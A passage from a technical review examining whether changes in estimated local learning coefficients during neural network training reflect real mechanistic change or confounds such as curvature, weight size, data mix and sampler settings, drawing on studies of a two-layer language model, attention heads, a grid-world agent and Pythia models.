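The split is exact for any loss, as long as every term uses the same draws from the posterior for the full loss. Each term depends on the group's share of the text and on how much the perturbations raise the loss on that group.

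Suppose 90% of the tokens in a text are easy and 10% are hard, and both groups start with a curvature of 1 along some direction in weight space. As the easy tokens become predictable, their curvature falls to 0.1, while the hard tokens' curvature stays at 1. Growing confidence can produce a fall this large. In a choice between two tokens, the curvature with respect to the difference between their logits drops tenfold when the probability of the correct token rises from 50% to about 97%.

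The total curvature falls from 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and the hard tokens' share of it rises from 10% to about 53%. The table shows the effect on λ̂ at the language model's settings, at the regression transformer's settings (nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3), and with no pull toward the checkpoint.

| Sampler settings | Easy tokens | Hard tokens | Total λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.080 to 0.009 | 0.009 to 0.010 | 0.089 to 0.020 |
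| Regression transformer | 0.375 to 0.116 | 0.042 to 0.128 | 0.417 to 0.244 |
| No pull | 0.450 to 0.237 | 0.050 to 0.263 | 0.500 to 0.500 |

At the language model's settings, λ̂ falls by more than three quarters, although λ stays at 1/2 and the network has learned nothing about the hard tokens. The hard tokens' term rises in every row because the loss on the easy tokens confines the sampler less tightly, and the larger perturbations worsen predictions of the hard tokens more. A change in one group's term is therefore not evidence that the network has changed how it handles that group.

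λ̂ can also rise and then fall as the model grows steadily more confident in a single prediction, because the curvature of the loss can do the same. If a weight affects only the correct token's logit, the curvature along that weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that token. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and uniform initial predictions, p(1 − p) starts at about 0.0002, peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to about 0.01 when p is 99%.

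### Why a fixed evaluation set is not enough

Reusing the same text batches at every checkpoint, as Hoogland and colleagues did, holds only the shares pₖ constant. In the example, 90% of the tokens are easy both times, but λ̂ still falls because the loss on those tokens has become less curved. A larger or more representative evaluation set would not prevent this, since the change comes from the network's growing confidence rather than sampling error.

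A useful check would be to save each token's loss during the usual sampling run and add up the terms for different groups of tokens. This needs no extra sampling, because the model already computes a loss for each token. It would show which tokens a change in λ̂ came from, but not whether a new mechanism or larger perturbations had changed their losses.

An estimate on the hard tokens alone would avoid the influence of the easy ones. In the example, it would be 0.089 at both checkpoints. The groups would have to stay the same across checkpoints, because if "hard" meant whatever the current model predicts badly, the group would change during training.

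Loss of curvature on tokens the model has already learned cannot explain the main rises in the language model's λ̂, because it lowers λ̂. It could have made those rises smaller or contributed to the fall in the third stage.

### The same weights on other texts

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated λ for the same two-layer design with other texts and with selected weights. Their weight-refined estimates cover one component at a time, such as an attention head. For the data-refined estimates, they computed both the sampler's gradients and the recorded losses on the chosen text. Changing the text therefore changes which weights are sampled as well as the losses that are averaged, so a data-refined estimate differs from one group's term in the split above.

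With all the weights free to vary, they compared the Pile with children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, three human languages and three programming languages. Most of these texts, but not the programming languages, gave curves that looked like vertically shifted copies of the curve for the Pile. Among the abstracts, mathematics had the highest estimates, followed by computer science, physics and economics. These differences come from the data, since the same network is used for every dataset at each checkpoint.

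The similar shapes are some evidence that the main stages do not depend on the choice of evaluation text. They do not rule out causes that affect the estimates on all the texts, such as a change in the scale of the weights.

The third stage was less stable. The fall was larger and lasted longer on scientific abstracts, and it flattened out on several other texts. For some texts, the stage ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. Wang and colleagues attribute these shifts mainly to an increase in nβ from 23 to 30, not to the texts. This is plausible under the quadratic formula, because a higher nβ gives shallow directions a larger share of the estimate. If curvature is rising in some directions and falling in others, this larger share could change when the two effects balance. A stage's boundaries may therefore depend on the sampler's settings as well as on the network.

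### Two induction heads that differ on code

The estimates for individual heads are more informative. Wang and colleagues first classified the 16 heads by function, using evidence other than λ̂. Besides previous-token and induction heads, they found one head that attends to the current token and eleven that help predict multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps. They then grouped the heads by the shapes of their λ̂ curves over training, and these groups matched the functional types. Multigram heads with higher final estimates had memorized more sequences.

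The two induction heads, labeled 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical final estimates on the Pile. On code from GitHub, 1:6 had a clearly higher estimate. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 specializes in repeated patterns common in code. To check, they replaced each head's output with its average and looked for the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For 1:6, these examples contained more punctuation and special characters.

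In the preprint of this study, Wang and colleagues (2024) also report that the code estimates for head 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before those for head 1:6. They then removed one head at a time and measured how much predictions improved between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This improvement appeared at different times for the two heads, matching the peaks in λ̂. In this case, changing the data revealed a real difference between mechanisms, which the ablations confirm independently.

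The two induction heads had higher λ̂ on code than on the Pile, as Wang and colleagues had expected, but this does not necessarily imply a difference in λ. Suppose that code makes up a share p of the training text, and that the checkpoint is a minimum of both the loss on code and the loss on the rest of the text.

1. Any small change to a head's weights then raises the loss on the full text by at least p times as much as it raises the loss on code.
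2. If the rise on the full text is below ε, the rise on code must be below ε/p.
3. The low-loss region on code is therefore at least as large, apart from a constant factor in ε, which cannot affect the exponent.
4. So λ on code cannot be higher than λ on the full text.

Under these assumptions, something other than λ must raise the estimate on code, and dilution is the obvious candidate. Suppose that the loss curvature along one direction in an induction head's weights is 5 on code and 0.5 on other text, and that 10% of the text is code. The curvature on the full mixture is then 0.95. At the settings Hoogland and colleagues used, the direction would contribute 0.26 to λ̂ on code and 0.09 on the mixture, although it would contribute 1/2 to λ on both. The data-refined estimate is still useful here because it shows how strongly predictions of code depend on the head.

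### Data from a one-layer model

Wang and colleagues also estimated the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer transformer. Such a model can predict simple multigrams but cannot form an induction circuit, so they expected these estimates to reflect what each head had learned about the simple patterns. Early in training, the curves of these estimates resembled those for the Pile. They began to diverge around the third stage, when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model.

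In the third stage, the estimates on the generated data began to fall for the first layer's multigram heads and rose for the second layer's heads. Wang and colleagues infer that the first-layer heads were forgetting simple sequences and starting to help the second layer predict more complex ones. They call this arrangement a multigram circuit.

These estimates can also fall when the head has lost no information. Once the two-layer model predicts differently from the one-layer model, its checkpoint is no longer close to a minimum of the loss on the generated data. As in the one-weight classifier, the sampler can then reduce the loss, here by moving toward the one-layer model's simpler predictions, and this lowers λ̂.

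Other evidence makes it more likely that these heads really changed. At step 8,500, removing head 0:7 in the first layer mostly damaged predictions of short sequences, such as the parts of "transactions". By the end of training, removing it mostly damaged predictions of closing brackets and quotation marks, which head 1:5 in the second layer also specializes in. Wang and colleagues then used path patching, which changes what one component receives from another without changing the sender's other effects. Disrupting what 1:5 received from the first layer's multigram heads made nested brackets harder to predict, and this dependence appeared at about the time they expected.

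Some of this reorganization took place in the fifth stage, when λ̂ for the whole network rose by only 1.77. At step 8,500, for example, a first-layer head was responsible for predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but a second-layer head had taken over by the end. Individual heads can evidently switch roles while the estimate for the whole network barely changes.

### Limits and comparisons with other measures

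Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are probably not minima and that nobody knows the true λ of these networks. They have some confidence that λ̂ ranks the heads correctly, but they do not rely on its absolute values.

The quadratic formula shows that even the ranking of heads can be wrong. If one head has 100 directions of curvature 0.1 and another has ten directions of curvature 10, their λ values are 50 and 5. At the settings Hoogland and colleagues used, the estimates would be 1.1 and 3.4, which reverses the order. Nothing suggests that the heads in this model differ in such a simple way, but a correct ranking requires them to have similar distributions of curvature, which Wang and colleagues do not establish.

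They compared λ̂ with the trace of the Hessian, which they estimated by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s. For the full network, the trace changed at the boundary between the first two stages and at the start of the fourth, but did not distinguish the second stage from the third. It kept rising in the fifth stage, when λ̂ had almost levelled off. For individual heads, the trace partly separated the functional types in the first layer, but the separation was less clear in the second layer, and many of the curves were noisy.

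Wang and colleagues regard this as tentative evidence that λ̂ contains information that the trace does not. But, as with the regression transformer, the two measures could disagree even for a purely quadratic loss, so the comparison does not show that λ̂ reflects a change in λ. Applying the quadratic formula to the full range of curvatures would be a fairer test.

Ablation replaces a head's whole output, while λ̂ measures the effect of small changes to the head's weights. The two measures need not agree, so ablation is a good check on the roles that Wang and colleagues inferred from λ̂. Their classification has gaps because the automatic procedure gives each head the label that explains the largest number of its most affected tokens, even if many remain unexplained. Bracket patterns explained 98% of those tokens for head 1:5 but only 23% for head 0:7. Wang and colleagues inspected the remaining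 examples by hand.

### An agent that generates its own data

In reinforcement learning, the data depend even more directly on the network, because an agent's actions determine what it observes next. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* trained a convolutional network to reach a goal on an 11 × 11 grid. The goal was in the top-left corner in 40% of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. To estimate λ, the paper replaced the loss with regret, which is the amount by which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible.

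Agents typically learned in three phases. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner and took the goal if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the goal. Over 25 training runs, the average λ̂ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The weight norm rose steadily from about 70 to 77, without matching jumps. Such a small, gradual change is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold increase in λ̂.

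For these estimates, the researchers used the same mixture of goal positions and the same reward rule at every checkpoint. They also recommend a fixed regret function for comparing agents trained under different conditions. This keeps the task the same, but the situations the agent encounters still vary because the perturbed network generated new episodes by acting in the grid at every sampling step. An agent that moves only up and left never visits the squares below or to the right of its starting point in that episode, while one that heads straight for the goal may do so. The researchers generated new episodes because this usually gives lower variance than reweighting episodes from the original checkpoint, and both methods have the same expected value. Regret itself depends on the agent's route, so neither method removes that dependence.

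Within the third phase, λ̂ gradually declined in every run, although the policy and its regret barely changed. The researchers attribute the decline to training finding simpler representations of the same policy. Growing confidence could also cause it, as in the one-weight classifier, because a softmax always leaves a wrong move some probability, which training can keep reducing. If that probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, the curvature of the regret in the corresponding direction falls about tenfold, but the change in behavior would be hard to see on a plot. At the study's settings (nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200), a direction whose curvature fell from 1 to 0.1 would contribute 0.17 to λ̂ instead of 0.42, ignoring the effect of the slope.

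The researchers also estimated λ using only episodes with the goal in the corner. Agents in the second and third phases perform optimally in these episodes, so better performance on them cannot explain why λ̂ often spiked or changed slope when an agent moved from one phase to the other. In this case the agent had acquired a new ability that was visible only in episodes outside the evaluation data. These estimates varied much more within and between runs than those on the full mixture, so a spike in a single run would be weak evidence without a separate test of the agent's behavior.

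## How far the studies rule out these causes

In all seven cases, anything that makes the loss steeper or shallower can change λ̂ at fixed nβ and γ. The true λ provably stays the same in the rescaled ReLU networks, and when the weights that feed into a normalization layer grow. For the classifier whose weights keep growing, the loss has no minimum, so there is no λ to estimate. Two deep linear networks with identical outputs can have different values of λ.

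In the other cases, nobody knows how much of the change in the estimate comes from a change in λ. The true λ may have fallen in modular addition, where hidden units can drop out, and in the regression transformer, where normalization gains go to zero. In the image classifier trained at different learning rates, either λ or the curvature could have changed. In the two-layer language model, tokens that the network already predicts well can lose influence while new circuits form.

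### Which causes each study controls

The table covers the main published measurements. "Removed" means the cause could not differ between the estimates being compared. "Measured" means the researchers recorded the cause or deliberately varied it. The data column is about which examples dominate the loss, which a fixed evaluation set does not control. "Settings only" means the sampler's settings stayed the same, but its errors could still vary with the curvature. The modular-addition row combines two studies and shows the better of their marks for each cause.

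| Study | Weight norm | Learning rate | Normalization | Loss scale | Data | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and Lau, rescaled ReLU networks | Measured | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Measured |
| Van Wingerden; Cullen and colleagues, modular addition | Measured | Measured | Removed | Measured | Not addressed | Measured |
| Chun, single linear layers | Not addressed | Not addressed | Measured | Removed | Measured | Settings only |
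| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | Not addressed | Measured | Not addressed | Measured | Not addressed | Settings only |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformer | Measured | Not addressed | Measured | Measured | Removed | Settings only |
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | Measured | Removed | Not addressed | Measured | Not addressed | Settings only |
| Wang and colleagues, one checkpoint on several texts | Removed | Removed | Removed | Not addressed | Measured | Settings only |
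| Ji and colleagues, Pythia-1B | Measured | Not addressed | Not addressed | Measured | Measured | Removed |
| *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Pythia models | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Settings only |

Only the row for the test on rescaled ReLU networks has no gap, and that test involves no training between estimates. The studies that follow a network through training control least for the learning rate and normalization.

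### What the common controls can exclude

Fixing the sampler settings and random seeds prevents the settings and the injected noise from causing differences between checkpoints, but it does not make the estimates comparable in every other way. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which compares checkpoints of one model at fixed settings, explicitly assumes that the effect of temperature does not confound the comparison.

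Ji and colleagues measured the total curvature of some components of Pythia-1B on two scales. On the first, a unit of perturbation always had the same absolute size, as it does with a fixed γ. On the second, it was proportional to the current size of the weights. During training, their measure of curvature for the feed-forward block in the third layer fell from 2.80 to 0.51 on the first scale and rose from 0.125 to 0.51 on the second. When the pull dominates, λ̂ is proportional to total curvature, so the choice of scale could determine whether λ̂ rises or falls.

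Plotting the weight norm is a weak control. It can rule out the norm as the cause if the norm barely changes while λ̂ changes a lot, as in the grid-world agents. But the total norm can stay constant while one layer's weights grow and another's shrink.

A better method is to control statistically for the size of each component's weights, as Ji and colleagues did. They used a linear probe to measure how well the network's activations encode the distance to the last unclosed bracket, a feature that the network learns during training. After they controlled for time and loss, the median rank correlation between a component's λ̂ and the growth of this feature was 0.61. Controlling for weight size as well lowered it to 0.46. With two types of bracket instead of four, the correlation after all three controls was only 0.24. Weight size therefore accounted for some of the correlation but not all of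 it.

Training with several seeds can show that a feature of the curve does not depend on the particular initial weights or batch order, but it cannot rule out a learning rate schedule, weight decay or a sampler error as the cause, because these recur in every run.

Comparing λ̂ with the trace or the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian can show that λ̂ is not simply proportional to them, but ruling out curvature as the cause requires the full range of curvatures. Ji and colleagues estimated that range for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, and for a subset they also sampled how far the loss departs from its quadratic approximation. At a high ratio of nβ to γ, this departure accounted for a median of 0.03% of the estimate, so λ̂ was almost entirely curvature, at least for small perturbations on this one task. With perturbations 40% as large as a typical weight, the excess over the quadratic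 estimate reached 44% in one feed-forward block, but those perturbations no longer preserved the model's predictions.

Separate measurements of behavior are the best of the common controls. Ablations, attention scores and path patching can show that a mechanism formed, and Wang and colleagues used λ̂ to predict a head's specialty before they ablated it. But these measurements don't establish why λ̂ changed.

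### Why coincidence in time is not enough

A new behavior and a change in λ̂ can have a common cause. When the learning rate drops, for example, the weights settle and the loss falls, which may make a half-formed behavior visible. The curvature can rise at the same time and raise λ̂. Similarly, weight decay in modular addition could both help the network generalize and shrink the weights that λ̂ depends on. More checkpoints would date the two changes more precisely but would not rule out a common cause.

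The new behavior can also change λ̂ simply by lowering the loss. The clearest example comes from a sweep in which Ji and colleagues used a very weak pull. At the final checkpoint, the perturbations raised the whole model's loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens. If the perturbed network is always about equally bad, then

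λ̂ ≈ nβ · (constant − L(w*))

and the estimate rises whenever the loss falls, whatever the network has learned. Across all checkpoints, λ̂ for the whole model had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the loss. The constant explained much less from step 2,000 onwards, with an R² of 0.18 for two bracket types and 0.49 for four, so the estimate was not only a copy of the loss.

Comparing changes between adjacent checkpoints can make timing more informative because it removes slow trends. In Pythia-1B, changes in a component's total curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of deleting that component, after adjustment for loss, weight size and training step. Replacing the component's own deletion effect with the median effect across the model gave a correlation of 0.50, so most of the match came from a trend that the components shared.

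At a very high ratio of nβ to γ, the estimate was more specific to the component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own deletion effect and at 0.13 with the median effect. But for the 26 components of the bracket circuit, the correlation with their own effects was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues conclude that these components grew in importance along directions that the data already constrained. At that setting, λ̂ is approximately the number of constrained directions, so it can change little while a mechanism becomes stronger.

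Ji and colleagues traced the late rise in a typical component's curvature to weights earlier in the network and found that the component's own weights would have lowered it.

### Compressibility as an outside check

If λ̂ measures complexity, networks with a higher λ̂ should be harder to compress. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* tested this on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000. It left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared unstable.

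The main method was quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values on a grid. The researchers chose the grid's range to minimize the damage from rounding, then looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. The number of intervals in this grid rose linearly with λ̂ over much of training. The linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98 after the researchers excluded some checkpoints.

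Other methods gave less regular results:

- Quantization with a range set by the largest weight gave worse linear fits.
- Factorization, which replaces some weight matrices with products of smaller ones, mostly became harder as λ̂ rose. For the largest model, the trend flattened late in training.
- Removing attention heads and retraining gave curves too irregular to compare with λ̂.
- Random noise proportional to each weight did more damage at higher λ̂, as expected. Noise of a fixed absolute size gave a more complicated pattern, which the researchers think probably reflects changes in the size of the weights.

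The high R² is weaker evidence than it appears because both quantities mostly rise during training. The researchers note that compressibility looks much the same plotted against training step as against λ̂. Correlating the changes between adjacent checkpoints, as Ji and colleagues did for curvature, would be a stricter test.

The theory does not explain the size of the effect either. It predicts that the number of bits needed per weight is about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. At ε = 0.5, the logarithm is 1, so the prediction is about λ/d bits per weight. Going from 16 to 18 intervals takes 0.17 more bits per weight, so λ would have to rise by about 170 million in a model with a billion weights. The estimates of λ for these models are in the hundreds, and the researchers call these estimates unrealistic.

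Curvature is a simpler explanation. Rounding to a grid with spacing s raises a quadratic loss by about hs²/24 for each weight with curvature h. If every curvature quadruples, the spacing has to halve to keep the loss increase the same, so each weight needs one more bit. λ̂ rises even though λ stays the same. The formula for the number of bits omits this effect because it leaves out the constant factor in the volume law.

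Weight size can affect both measures, though not always in the same direction. If weights that feed into a normalization layer double, the best grid doubles in width and needs no more intervals, but λ̂ tends to fall. This would weaken the correlation. Quantization becomes harder when curvature rises relative to the size of the weights. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found higher relative curvature at the end of training than at step 2,000 in all seven components they report, by factors of about 1.3 to 17. They measured it only on brackets, but a similar rise on ordinary text could explain the loss of compressibility.

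The two measures also operate at different scales. At the study's nβ of 30, an estimate of 100 means that the perturbations raised the loss by 3.3 nats, while the tolerance for compression was 0.5. With perturbations this large, λ̂ could again partly follow the checkpoint's loss. If the perturbed loss stayed constant, a 0.5-nat drop in the checkpoint's loss would add 15 to λ̂. The compression results therefore support λ̂ as a rough index of how fragile a model's weights are, but they do not show that λ changed.

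### Experiments that would separate the causes

Five experiments would test the remaining explanations more directly. Researchers have already done parts of some of them.

| Experiment | Evidence for a non-mechanistic cause | Evidence against it | Nearest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale a checkpoint without changing its outputs | λ̂ changes about as much as it did in training | λ̂ stays within sampling error | Furman and Lau, on small ReLU networks |
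| Branch a run and change only the learning rate | λ̂ differs between branches while the mechanism is equally strong in both | λ̂ stays equal, or differs only when the mechanism does | D'Angelo and colleagues, without λ̂ |
| Sweep nβ and γ at every checkpoint | The difference between checkpoints vanishes as nβ/γ rises | The difference settles at a nonzero value | Ji and colleagues, for the quadratic part |
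| Split λ̂ by token group | The change comes from tokens that the mechanism does not help predict | The change comes from tokens that it does help predict | Wang and colleagues, on separate texts |
| Train matched runs in which the mechanism cannot form | The same change appears at the same point | The change is missing | Hoogland and colleagues, with a one-layer model |

The rescaling factor should match how much the weights grew or shrank during training, since a large enough factor will change λ̂ in almost any network. Researchers should also confirm that rescaling leaves the outputs unchanged, because many transformer weights are not exactly scale-invariant.

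For fully scale-invariant networks, the test can cover a whole run. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) shows that the networks' loss and accuracy depend on the learning rate and weight decay only through their product. With plain SGD, a second run could start with the initial weights doubled and use four times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay. Given the same batches, it would compute the same function as the first run at every step, with weights twice as large. Any difference between the two runs' λ̂ curves beyond sampling error would come from the size of the weights.

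A branched run needs care because changing the learning rate also changes how the weights grow. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) defines the effective learning rate as the nominal rate divided by the weight norm, so it falls as the weights grow even if the nominal rate is constant. A better approach than fixing the norm would be to let both branches train normally, record each layer's norm, and repeat the estimates with γ adjusted for any difference. Fixing the norm would also change the effective rate.

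Sweeping nβ and γ can help distinguish changes in curvature from newly constrained directions, because their effects on λ̂ depend differently on the ratio nβ/γ. At the language model's ratio of 0.217, a direction whose curvature rises from 1 to 10 adds 0.25 to λ̂, but at a ratio of 100 it adds less than 0.005. A flat direction that acquires a curvature of 1 adds 0.09 at the lower ratio and 0.495 at the higher one.

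A full sweep can reverse the impression from a single setting. In Pythia-1B, at a very high nβ/γ, the median estimate per unit of total curvature was about half as large at step 143,000 as at step 8,000. For a typical component whose total curvature doubled between those steps, λ̂ would double at a low ratio and hardly change at the high ratio. The results could still be inconclusive for this model because its estimates never levelled off as the ratio rose.

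Hoogland and colleagues show a grid of sampler settings for one checkpoint of the regression transformer, and they checked their chosen settings on some earlier checkpoints. Extending the grid to all of training would be feasible for small models. Their additional language-model curves took about two TPU-hours each with fewer chains, so curves for 25 combinations of nβ and γ would take about 50 TPU-hours. Hitchcock and Hoogland needed only about 15 minutes per curve for a single attention head.

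For an induction circuit, the split by tokens could compare those that complete a repeated sequence with all the others.

The one-layer language model, which cannot form an induction circuit, is already close to a matched run. Repeating its estimates with the two-layer model's sampler settings would be an easy first step. Another comparison comes from modular addition, where Panickssery and Vaintrob used random answer tables that a network can only memorize, but they compared this network with the generalizing networks only at the end of training.

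A closer match would keep both layers but prevent the second from reading the first layer's output. The blocked network would probably have a higher loss, so researchers would need to compare the runs at equal loss as well as at equal steps. They could avoid this difficulty by choosing a task that several algorithms solve equally well and comparing two networks that reached the same loss by different algorithms.
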